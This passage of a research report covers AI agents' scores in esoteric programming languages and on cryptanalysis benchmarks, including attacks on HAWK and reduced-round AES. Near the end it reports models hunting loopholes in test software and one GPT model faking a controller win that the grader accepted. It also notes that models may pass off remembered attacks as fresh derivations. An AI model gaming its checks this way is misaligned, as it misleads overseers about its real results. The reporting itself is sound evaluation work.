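The complete failure in Whitespace also had a simpler cause. The models added ordinary text, such as an introduction in English, even when the prompt ruled out everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The spaces between English words are Whitespace commands, so a single introductory sentence can ruin a program. Sharma and Chopra also checked whether the models' tokenisers garble long runs of blanks, but a correct program passed through them unchanged. The zero score therefore partly reflects a failure to output a bare program, which an agent can avoid by having a script write the file.

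### Agents with a workspace

In June, Sharma and colleagues gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a fixed order in one long session and kept its files throughout. It could run programs on its own test inputs without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem. Each submission returned the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the tests themselves.

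| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The four middle columns show problems solved out of 80. No agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems across three sessions. The two strongest agents solved at most two fewer problems per language when run in a different harness.

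The same agents score much closer together on mainstream programming. All six scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in public Python projects. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%. A developer who chose between those two models on their contest scores could not have predicted the 88-point gap between them in unfamiliar languages.

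Rarity doesn't explain which of the four languages were hardest. Sharma and colleagues counted files in public code and found Brainfuck roughly ten times as common as Befunge-98 or Whitespace and a hundred times as common as Shakespeare. Yet Brainfuck was the hardest language, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents, when it should have been the easiest if frequency were the main influence. However, all four languages are extremely rare compared with Python, so the differences among them may matter less than their shared rarity.

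### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. It also handwrote a 1,884-character program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, but that program failed the hidden tests. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, and their prompt didn't suggest it.

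The Python code does the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck laborious to write. It tracks which cell the program is on, so when the agent needs to move from cell 3 to cell 7, a function outputs four `>` commands. Other functions reserve cells for named quantities, copy values and add numbers digit by digit. When a test fails, the agent corrects the Python and regenerates the whole Brainfuck program. GPT-5.4 independently wrote a library with different function names but much the same structure.

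Generating the code with a Python function also keeps small errors from adding up, because a correct function produces correct output at any length. A model that wrote the code directly and got each character right 99.99% of the time would write 24,500 characters without a mistake only about 9% of the time.

Agents could also reuse what they had built. In a separate session, Opus was allowed to return to problems it had skipped. It first failed some of the hardest ones, including converting Roman numerals, but solved them later with a larger library. Reuse also saved tokens. Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with roughly half as many output tokens as Sonnet.

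To find out how much the strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade it. GPT-5.4 then solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The agents needed to write the generator in a general-purpose language they could already write well, but it didn't have to be Python. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 55 with generators in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

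The ban probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. To enforce it, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, so the agents also lost other uses of Python, such as scripts that run many tests at once. Even under the ban, both agents solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems, far more than any model did in the original benchmark. Better models and more chances to test code must therefore have helped the agents write Brainfuck directly.

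It is less clear whether metaprogramming mattered in Whitespace. According to the study's web summary by Sharma and colleagues, the agents solved the Whitespace problems without building a generator. But the paper's appendix describes Opus writing an 84-line Python program, before the first problem, that turned named instructions into the right spaces, tabs and line breaks. If other agents did the same, this would explain why even Kimi K2.5 solved 25 problems in a language where every model had previously scored zero.

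### Written advice and a helper library

Weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of metaprogramming, or because they couldn't make it work. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them help based on the stronger agents' sessions. In one condition, the agents received only written advice to treat Python "as a compiler, not a scratchpad", to store each number as a sign and a row of decimal digits, and to test inputs such as zero and negative numbers. In the other, they received the same advice and a small library of working code, without solutions to any of the problems.

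| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone barely helped. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98, and GPT-5.4 mini improved greatly. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the strategy but couldn't write reliable code for it themselves. Haiku couldn't use the code even when it was provided.

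The Brainfuck results are easier to interpret than the Befunge-98 ones because the Brainfuck library contained functions that a generator needs, such as decimal arithmetic and printing. The Befunge-98 library contained little more than a simulator, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked, yet GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 more problems with the library. Perhaps the agents gained from calling the simulator inside their own test scripts or inspecting what a program was doing at each step.

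### What changed between the two studies

The first version of the benchmark paper tested GPT-5.2 and a revised version tested GPT-5.4. Both reported scores between 0% and 11.2%. GPT-5.4 reached 99.7% in the agent study, and extra training can't explain the rise because the model was the same. However, the two studies' conditions differed in several ways.

| Condition | Original benchmark | Agents with a workspace |
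|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Running code | Testers ran each program, with up to five revisions in some conditions | The agent ran code itself, without limit |
| Feedback after a failure | Input, expected output and actual output for all six tests | Number of hidden tests passed |
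| Files kept between problems | None | All |

More generous grading is an unlikely explanation. In the conditions that allowed revisions, models in the original benchmark saw the right answer to every test they failed, while the agents had to invent their own tests. The three submissions per problem can't explain much either, since scores in most of the languages were still zero after eight attempts.

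The output limit may have mattered more than it appears to. If each character took one token, a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters would use about three-quarters of a 32,000-token response, leaving little room for reasoning. Repeated characters are often combined into fewer tokens, so the program could use much less of the response. An agent that generates the program with Python doesn't have to output it at all, because the Python script writes it straight to a file.

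Sharma and colleagues dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow, so the 99.7% excludes a language in which no model tested in the first version of the original benchmark had solved more than one problem. Whitespace had seemed just as hard for models, but it became the easiest of the four languages they tested. A similar rise in Unlambda scores is therefore plausible, but they didn't test it.

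### Why an early agent reached only 13.8%

On the benchmark's website, Sharma and Chopra report that OpenAI's Codex, running a variant of GPT-5.2, scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck even though it could run code. It solved 11 of the 20 easy problems and none of the others. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved ten problems. At the time, these results suggested that tools could roughly double a score but not close the gap between common and rare languages.

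In the logs, Codex usually solved text problems, such as reversing a string, within three attempts, but eight of its nine failures at the easy level involved reading or printing decimal numbers. On the addition problem, it first treated each number as a single digit, then tried to handle more digits, and finally printed fixed answers such as 12. Sharma and Chopra concluded that no amount of iteration would let a model construct the missing arithmetic from first principles, but a few months later Opus 4.6 did so in Python after one failed submission.

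Codex used an older model and had a limit on attempts, which the paper gives as five in one passage and ten in its log. Both probably held it back. But Sonnet 4.6, a newer model with unlimited test runs and a persistent workspace, solved 12 Brainfuck problems, only one more than Codex. It solved 64 once it had the library. So the early agent probably mainly lacked a working generator, more than extra time to run code.

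### Whether the languages are hard by design

An obvious objection to the original benchmark is that people designed these languages to be awkward. A low score in Brainfuck could then reflect how laborious it is to write, and would be weak evidence of how models handle a practical language that few people use.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't push leading models down to single-digit scores across a whole benchmark, since models can handle extreme difficulty elsewhere. They cite AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and found a faster way to multiply small matrices. They also cite a test of reasoning about mathematical functions, in which accuracy fell gradually as the functions became more complex, rather than dropping suddenly to zero as they saw in obscure languages.

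That argument is weak because Olympiad proofs and Brainfuck are hard in different ways. A system that finds a clever proof may still lose track of a memory cell. Hard tasks can also produce single-digit scores in a familiar setting. The best agent completed only 3.8% of the tasks in SaaS-Bench, which uses ordinary business software. Their reply has better evidence in the fact that models do well in Rust and other mainstream languages with less public code than Python. But Rust still has far more public code than Befunge-98, and its designers intended it for practical use.

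One of the authors also wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation in the prompts and an interpreter. This shows that the documentation is enough to solve the tasks, though not that the tasks are easy. The paper reports no human baseline.

The agent study gives better evidence, and it supports the objection. To write a correct Brainfuck generator, GPT-5.4 had to know what every Brainfuck command does and how to combine them. It already knew this or could work it out from a short reference card. But it couldn't reliably keep track of thousands of symbols by hand, which a human programmer would also struggle to do. For GPT-5.4, much of the original gap in Brainfuck therefore came from how laborious the language is to write. More Brainfuck in its training data might still have made it better at writing the language directly, and Sharma and Chopra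 say that settling the cause would require a synthetic language with controlled amounts of training exposure.

### Rare settings with a quick check and a familiar route

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is strong evidence that rarity alone need not cause a lasting drop. Nobody had a commercial reason to build training exercises in these languages, so the agent probably relied on general skill at programming and debugging. It could do so because it could test a program within seconds, and because it could work mostly in Python and use a script to translate the result into Brainfuck.

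Some practical niches have both features. A company's private configuration language, for example, may come with good documentation and a program that checks files for errors, and an agent can write Python to generate the files. A strong agent should do well there even if it has never seen the language. The weaker agents' results suggest that a cheaper model might need a library from a stronger model or a human expert.

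Proprietary moulding software is a less favourable case because its results are slower and harder to check, and no script can turn ordinary programming knowledge into a sensible choice of material or tolerance. The 80 problems are short exercises from an introductory programming course and need no specialist knowledge beyond the language itself. They therefore don't test how an agent would cope if both the language and the subject were unfamiliar, or if the task took weeks.

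Sharma and colleagues propose inventing a new language and separately varying its unfamiliarity, its complexity, program length and the agent's tools. A simple version could replace all of Python's keywords and function names with invented words. That language would be completely new to a model but no harder to write than Python. Assembly language, which controls a processor one instruction at a time, is laborious to write but has plenty of public text. If agents did well in the disguised Python and badly in assembly, the cause would be difficulty. The reverse result would be the clearest evidence yet that rarity has an effect.

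## Cryptography tasks from textbook questions to research targets

Cryptography allows a different comparison because tasks within this one subject range from exam questions to problems that no specialist has solved. It is also a small field. For *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort*, Green (2026) had AI models survey the research on attacking the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption, in which the encryption key can be public. The models found about 2,900 papers by about 3,240 authors.

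By 2025 the best models knew the textbook material about as well as doctoral students did, but they scored lower when they had to turn that knowledge into a working attack. They got much better at this in 2026, though most of their attempts on real designs still failed at this step.

### Questions, proofs and puzzles

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2025 on three kinds of cryptography task. The best models beat human experts on multiple-choice questions, came close to them on proofs and fell well behind them on capture-the-flag challenges.

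| Task | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% (o3) | 94.1% |
| 30 proofs from university exams and homework | 85.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 94.0% |
| 150 capture-the-flag challenges | 56.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 81.2% |

The expert scores in each row come from different groups. The first is the best score among three doctoral students who had a textbook open. The second comes from the top five marks for each exam or assignment, and the third from the ten highest finishers in each contest. These are demanding standards, but the first is not very stable. The project page that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 lists the best student's score as only 78.5%, which would increase o3's lead from 4 points to 19.

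Many of the proofs were fluent but wrong. One problem involved a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Several models proposed writing the string twice, which anyone could detect by comparing the two halves. On another problem, 15 of the 17 models designed a correct encryption scheme, but none fully proved it secure.

In the capture-the-flag challenges, models did best when the weakness was well known. The RSA puzzle with exponents 71 and 101 is a typical case. In a version with small numbers, the modulus is 187, which is 11 × 17, and the message is 5. The two encrypted versions are 5⁷¹ mod 187 = 27 and 5¹⁰¹ mod 187 = 82. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding common factors, also gives the multipliers 37 and −26, which satisfy 37 × 71 − 26 × 101 = 1. The attacker therefore calculates 27³⁷ mod 187 =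 91 and 82⁻²⁶ mod 187 = 185. Their product is 16,835, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 187, so the attacker recovers the message without factoring the modulus.

Models without tools could make mistakes even with numbers this small. On a multiple-choice question with the same modulus, GPT-4.1 calculated 44² mod 187 as 65 instead of 66, then chose "None of the above". The agents could run scripts in the capture-the-flag challenges, so poor arithmetic explains little of their 25-point deficit.

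Wang and colleagues think the models relied too much on familiar attacks. One puzzle used two encryptions of the same message, one of the original text and one of the text with its letters shifted by 13 places. The weakness was the relation between the two versions, but one model kept trying standard ways to factor the modulus. In another puzzle, o4-mini-high used an attack that works only when the secret number has few ones in binary, without checking whether this one did. Models also did badly on puzzles about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which need more advanced mathematics.

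Memorised solutions don't seem to have helped much. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the 85 challenges that had official solutions online and 68% of the other 65. The other models also did worse on the challenges with online solutions. Contest organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, so this doesn't rule out some benefit from memory.

The three rows also differ in difficulty. The multiple-choice questions come from course exams and practice sites, while the puzzles come from professional contests. An expert scored 94% on the questions and about 81% on the puzzles, so some of the models' drop is due to the puzzles being harder. But the models dropped 42 points, about three times as much as the expert.

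Newer models' scores also vary more by type of task than by topic. *CESBench*, published in September 2026, tested 11 models on cryptographic engineering for small connected devices. The models' pooled scores ranged from 93.3% on multiple choice to 47.2% on tasks it classes as judgment, while scores on five of its six topics were within three points of one another. If missing text about particular topics were the main problem, one would expect larger differences between topics. However, all six topics belong to the same speciality and may be about equally well documented.

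### Identifying ciphers in compiled programs

Contest puzzles usually come with source code. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) instead gives agents compiled programs and a tool's rough reconstruction of the code. Each program encrypts the user's input with a hidden key and compares the result with a stored value. An agent earns up to 25 points each for naming the cipher, finding the key, writing a Python program that encrypts in the same way, and finding the input that the program accepts. The 432 programs cover 48 ciphers in nine versions each.

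GPT-5.4 scored 64.0 points out of 100, the highest of eight models, while a team of three experts scored 92.2. These scores understate the gap, because the experts worked only on 48 programs from the hardest level. On those programs, GPT-5.4 scored 47.6. It found the accepted input for 40% of them, compared with 90% for the experts, even though the model had three attempts at each program and the experts had one.

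The harness accounts for part of this difference. GPT-5.4 scored 62.7 on programs at the hardest level in OpenAI's Codex harness. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Codex made it easier to change a few lines, run the program and inspect intermediate values. In one case, GPT-5.4 roughly located its mistake in both harnesses but corrected it only in Codex.

The scores for individual ciphers are useful evidence about rarity, because the task stays the same and only the cipher changes.

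| Cipher | Average of eight models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| RC4 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Camellia | 76.5 | 100.0 |
| DES | 63.9 | 94.4 |
| LEA | 15.6 | 27.8 |
| ARIA | 14.4 | 36.0 |
| SC2000 | 13.2 | 25.0 |

Models often mistook less familiar ciphers for famous ones. They identified ARIA, Square and MAGENTA as AES, the most widely used block cipher, and SC2000 as DES, the predecessor of AES. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly answered "AES" 306 times. The less familiar ciphers do share a general structure with the famous ones, so the mistakes had some basis. But the models settled on a name too early, whereas the experts considered several candidates and looked for details that would distinguish them.

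This fits the thin-data explanation, although ciphers also differ in complexity. RC4 takes only a few lines of code, so its simplicity could explain its high score. The contrast between Camellia and ARIA is better evidence, since both encrypt 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key and neither is especially short. However, nobody has counted how often each appears in training data, and the experts also had trouble identifying ciphers with little public documentation. With some types of cipher, though, the experts recovered the hidden input without identifying the cipher, while agents kept trying to confirm a guess.

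Some cryptographic work also uses rare languages. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine older models on the languages of seven tools that check security proofs. The best, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100. Most models could explain an existing description of a scheme or fill in a gap, but they struggled to write a new one that the tool would accept. This result may be a poor guide to current agents, because agents improved so much in obscure programming languages once they could run code.

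### Security games

Contest puzzles are always designed to have a solution. Fluri and colleagues instead used real cryptographic designs, mostly entries in four competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. Their benchmark has 191 tasks. For 49, researchers had already published an attack fast enough to run. For the other 142, with four borderline exceptions, they had found either no attack or only attacks too slow to run.

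Cryptographers define security through games, and the benchmark uses these definitions to check attacks. A separate program, the controller, creates a secret key and answers certain requests. In a key-recovery game, the attacker can ask it to encrypt chosen messages and wins by finding the key. In a forgery game, the attacker wins by producing a message with a valid authentication tag, a short code meant to prove who sent it. For hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint, the attacker must find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

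Another kind of game tests whether encrypted text reveals anything about the original message. The attacker submits two messages, the controller encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker must work out which. In a stricter version, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any other encrypted text. The benchmark requires 17 wins out of 20 in these games.

The 17-win rule makes false successes rare, but it also rejects some real attacks. A cryptographer would consider a cipher badly broken if an attack could win such a game 75% of the time, yet that attack would reach 17 wins in only about 23% of tests.

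The agent could read the design's source code and choose which game to play. It had two hours to write an attack script, which could then run for up to two hours against fresh secrets. Each model made two complete runs, and a design counted as broken if either run succeeded. Agents had internet access for installing software but were instructed not to look up the design or attacks on it.

### Weakened versions

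An attack on a full-strength design may be far too slow to test, so for most designs with no known practical attack, Fluri and colleagues also made three weakened versions. This is normal practice in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step over several rounds, and researchers measure progress by how many rounds they can break.

The difficulty of breaking a cipher can rise suddenly as rounds are added. The best known attack on AES takes about 2¹⁶ steps against five rounds, which a laptop finishes almost at once, and about 2⁴⁰ against six, which is still feasible. Against seven rounds it takes about 2⁹⁹, far too many to run.

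Claude Opus 4.8 proposed settings for weakened versions of designs that had no established way to weaken them. The easy versions were supposed to take 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ steps to break, the medium ones 2⁴⁰ to 2⁶⁰, and the hard ones 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰. If each of the agents' eight processor cores did a billion steps a second, together they could do about 2⁴⁶ steps in two hours. Breaking a hard version as intended would take at least 16,000 times too long, so a model could succeed only if it found a much better attack or the weakened version had an unintended flaw.

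### Results by model and type of design

The table shows the share of designs that each model broke. The last column comes from a later test in which Mythos 5 had 16 hours per task.

| Type of design | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| Weakened, easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
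| Weakened, medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Weakened, hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Full strength, no known practical attack | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

Fluri and colleagues sorted the designs by whether people had already broken them. The second group contains only unbroken designs, so published human work would score close to zero on it. The large drop from the first row to the last therefore does not mean that models are worse than specialists at harder problems. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many of the 49 designs in the first group a specialist could break in two hours.

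The first row does show how fast models have improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 designs, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, and Sonnet 4.6 broke 34. Sonnet 4.5 could often name the weakness and the right attack but could not write working code. Better general programming skill might therefore explain much of the improvement, though Anthropic may also have trained Sonnet 4.6 on similar tasks.

### Design flaws, coding errors and artefacts

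An agent can win a security game by exploiting a mistake in the program that implements a cipher, without finding a flaw in the cipher's design. Among designs with known attacks, each model exploited the design in about 78% of its wins. The other wins relied on errors in the designers' code, such as skipping the authentication check when the input was empty.

At full strength, the proportions were very different. The five models broke 14 designs that had no known practical attack, but only two of them because of a flaw in the design. Another two had incomplete specifications. LIMA's specification, for example, doesn't require programs to reject unusual ways of writing the same number, so an attacker can rewrite an encrypted text in different bytes and ask for it to be decrypted as if it were new. All five models found this attack.

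The other ten were coding errors. In the hash function Twister, a mistake with a memory address made the program skip parts of the message. Finding such a bug matters to anyone who uses the code, but it mostly takes careful reading of C code, which models have practiced a lot. These successes are therefore weak evidence of skill in cryptanalysis.

The two design flaws are better evidence. SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme, which keeps messages secret and detects tampering. It mixes the key into an internal state, then scrambles that state. But when the message and the accompanying data are both empty, one version of SpoC skips the first scrambling. An attacker can compare the replies to an empty message and a very short one to learn the whole state as it stands after only one scrambling. Scrambling is reversible, so the attacker can undo it and read the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5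 found this attack independently, using the same two requests. Earlier published attacks needed a shortened version of the cipher or a lot of data.

KINDI is a public-key method for agreeing on a secret key. Such methods usually protect themselves by decrypting each message, encrypting the result again and rejecting the message if the two encrypted texts differ. KINDI's designers left out this slow step because they thought they had proved that only one encrypted text could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that this was false, because a slightly altered text sometimes gives the same key. Whether it does depends on the secret, so an attacker can learn the secret by trying many alterations and seeing which ones still work. Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this error.

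Neither attack needed to solve the hard mathematical problem behind the cipher. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, found the same pattern when agents proposed and tested attacks before a person reviewed the evidence. Eight published constructions failed at their stated settings or claims, and each failure was "one level above its supporting assumption". In one case, a commitment scheme, which should stop an author from changing a hidden message later, could be opened to reveal any message. Patient checking of special cases and proofs can find such errors, and many designs in this small field may have received little of it.

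The successful attacks on weakened versions also varied in quality. Each model had eight or nine that worked only because of how the design had been weakened. For example, shortening a loop in Twister kept the program from reading the last words of the message. Most of the genuine attacks used textbook methods on easy versions. Mythos 5 broke 38 easy versions this way, and the other models broke between 13 and 21 each. On hard versions, Mythos 5 had about eight genuine attacks and the others had about one each.

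### Attacks that models identified but did not finish

When a model failed on a design with a known attack, its transcript usually showed that it had found the right weakness, and often the right attack as well. Twenty-four of the 49 designs were broken by all five models. On the rest, the models mostly noticed the same weaknesses but differed in whether they could produce a working script in time. Five designs were broken only by Mythos 5, which wrote specialised code for them while other models used general software.

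Two mistakes were especially common. The first was choosing an unnecessarily hard game. Opus 4.8 failed on three designs this way when it could have forged a message, as the other models did. The second was giving the whole problem to a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations), which didn't finish. On a shortened version of the cipher SIMON, Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out that it should use a more specialised attack, but went back to the solver each time.

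Fluri and colleagues describe these as failures of implementation rather than analysis. That seems right for DME, where Mythos 5 had derived the solution within two hours but had no time to code it. The SIMON case is less clear, because choosing a method that can finish is a large part of a cryptanalyst's skill. A reader who already knows the published attack will also recognise the right idea in a transcript more easily.

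The test with 16 hours per task gives more direct evidence. Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 designs with known attacks, up from 42 in the two-hour test. It also broke at least one version of 75 of the others, up from 61. Fifty-seven tasks changed from failure to success, and in about 49 of them Mythos 5 had already found the weakness in the two-hour run. It broke SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours, after 8.9 hours. Twelve tasks changed from success to failure, so some of the changes were due to chance.

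This fits the fourth explanation well, since the agent often had the right idea but needed more time to build and run the attack. More time helped less at full strength, where Mythos 5 broke nine more designs, but mostly by exploiting coding errors. Altogether, it failed 386 tasks under both limits. In some of these, it had found a valid collision or recovered a key but had not turned the result into a script that won the game, and a little human help might have been enough.

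### Memory or reasoning

Models could have broken the first group of designs by remembering the published attacks, so Fluri and colleagues checked the transcripts for signs of this. Claude models often named a known attack as soon as they saw the code. Opus 4.8, for example, recognised RLCE-KEM and rebuilt a complicated published attack on it in about 100 minutes. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rarely mentioned earlier work and usually reconstructed an attack from the source code.

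Transcripts are poor evidence of whether an agent remembered an attack, however, because agents were told not to recall solutions from training. On one design, Mythos 5 wrote that "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". A model following this instruction might present a remembered attack as its own derivation. A model may also remember an attack without using it. Sonnet 5 recognised FEAL-4, a cipher that textbooks use to teach a particular attack, but broke it with a general solver.

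In a second test, three models received a document describing the published attack. With it, Opus 4.8 went from breaking 36 designs to breaking 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. If failures came mainly from not knowing the attack, the stronger models should have gained more. Mythos 5 broke two more designs with the document, compared with five more when given 14 extra hours.

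Opus 4.8 gained most from the documents because it had often attacked the wrong target. On BIG QUAKE, it had tried to solve the hard mathematical problem at the centre of the design. From the document, it learned of a public part of the encrypted text that made this unnecessary. But a document could also make results worse. On pqsigrm, Sonnet 5 forged a signature within seconds without the paper. After reading it, the model tried the published attack, which needs about 4,000 requests, and didn't finish.

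Models never opened the document in close to half of the tasks they solved with it available. The test therefore measures the effect of offering the information, and some of the improvement may be random variation. The document also supplied only the particular attack, and the models already knew the general methods that most of these attacks use, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do if their training data had contained no cryptanalysis.

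The third test used an attack that was too recent to be in the models' training data. Researchers published it in May 2026, and all the training cutoffs that developers had disclosed were in January 2026 or earlier. The attack targets the function at the core of AIMer, a signature scheme that won a Korean competition for designs meant to resist quantum computers.

AIMer's public key contains a number that can change while the secret stays the same. The attack assumes that someone has misused the scheme by using one secret with many of these numbers. Each number gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task is harder with fewer numbers. Fluri and colleagues set five limits on how many the attacker gets and tested six models, including the older Opus 4.7.

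| Numbers available | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| About 256 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

The published paper has a simple method that needs about 109 numbers and a much more advanced one that works with as few as 11. The successful models all used simple algebra. With 150 and 25 numbers, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out, which reduced the number needed to about 24. The paper doesn't use this trick, so the models are very unlikely to have copied it. No model found the advanced method, even when it would have been the fastest.

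These results are good evidence that models can work out an unfamiliar attack, but weak evidence about the limits of their ability. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 numbers and failed with 256, but it could have ignored the extra ones, so the failure must have come from how that particular run went. The published attack takes about 33 hours with 11 numbers, so it would also have failed if the usual two-hour limits applied. The advanced method was also new research, which few human specialists could have invented in an afternoon.

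### Designs that may have no attack

Some tasks in the second group probably have no solution. Cryptographers hope that AES is one of them, in which case even a perfect agent would always fail on it. Fluri and colleagues admit that they can't tell when models have reached the highest possible score. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on AES shortened to seven rounds. Aumasson (2026) later suggested in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the failure to find a stronger attack on AES was perhaps more significant. The benchmark gives no credit for such a finding, so an agent that searches thoroughly and reports that a design looks secure gets the same zero as one that gives up at once.

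When they judged a design secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 did this most, running hundreds of automated sessions for a single idea. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model had set up a fake controller that reported a win, and the grader accepted it. Opus 4.8 usually built its own copy of the cipher instead, tried a real attack on it and then reported that it had failed.

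The results also leave out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models that safeguards blocked. Developers made their safeguards much stricter for this kind of work during 2026. In Chen and colleagues' tests, published in April, GPT-5.4 refused only 9 of 1,041 attempts. By July, Fluri and colleagues could test Mythos 5 only because their team included researchers from Anthropic.

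## What AI discoveries in cryptography show about the limit

Fluri and colleagues gave models two hours per task, or 16 at most. With several days and some human direction, models have found attacks that specialists had missed, so it is no longer generally true that agents fail at advanced cryptography. The newest findings are the most serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

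The two companies are keeping their methods secret. In July, Anthropic published two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and these show much more about how an agent makes such a discovery.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a NIST competition. It survived two years of expert review and reached the third round.

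HAWK's public key describes a simple lattice in disguise, and the private key removes the disguise. An attacker who wants the private key has to solve a version of the lattice isomorphism problem, which means finding a way to turn one description of a lattice into another.

Symmetries can make this easier. A grid of squares, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Mathematicians call a movement that maps a lattice onto itself an automorphism. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism could use it against such a scheme, but they hadn't determined whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Anthropic reports that Mythos found one, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities an attacker has to search.

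For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, says this turns an impractical attack into one that takes a few hours on a single server.

HAWK-256 is only a toy version, though. Aumasson gives figures for the larger HAWK-512, which its designers intended to need 2¹²⁸ operations to break. The attack lowers that to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and speculatively to 2⁸¹. Even the lower figure is impractical. Anthropic says HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its original security. That would remove much of the reason to use it, since its main attraction was efficiency. According to Birch, the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

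The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of Mythos worked together in a harness with mathematical software and access to published research. They began with an extensive literature review. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

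The attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos applied known tools to the scheme more thoroughly than anyone had before, at least in public. Naskrecki's largely autonomous agents also broke designs without solving the hard problems those designs rely on.

### A faster attack on seven rounds of AES

AES is a symmetric cipher, so it uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Mythos improved the best attack of its type on a version of AES reduced from ten rounds to seven.

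The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker calculates many intermediate results in advance and stores them in a huge table, then compares them with results calculated from real encryptions. At one stage of the earlier attack, the calculation depended on an unknown value with 256 possibilities, so the attacker had to try each one and look up the result.

Mythos devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 possibilities, so the attacker needs only one lookup. As a simpler example, suppose a cipher adds an unknown number *k* to every entry in a list, and the attacker sees 5 + *k*, 9 + *k* and 2 + *k*. The differences between neighbouring entries are 4 and −7 whatever *k* is, so an attacker who indexes the table by these differences doesn't have to guess *k*.

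The unknown value in AES affects the data in a more complicated way, and the fingerprint, which Mythos named the Möbius Bridge, takes longer to calculate. With some other improvements, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how one measures the running time.

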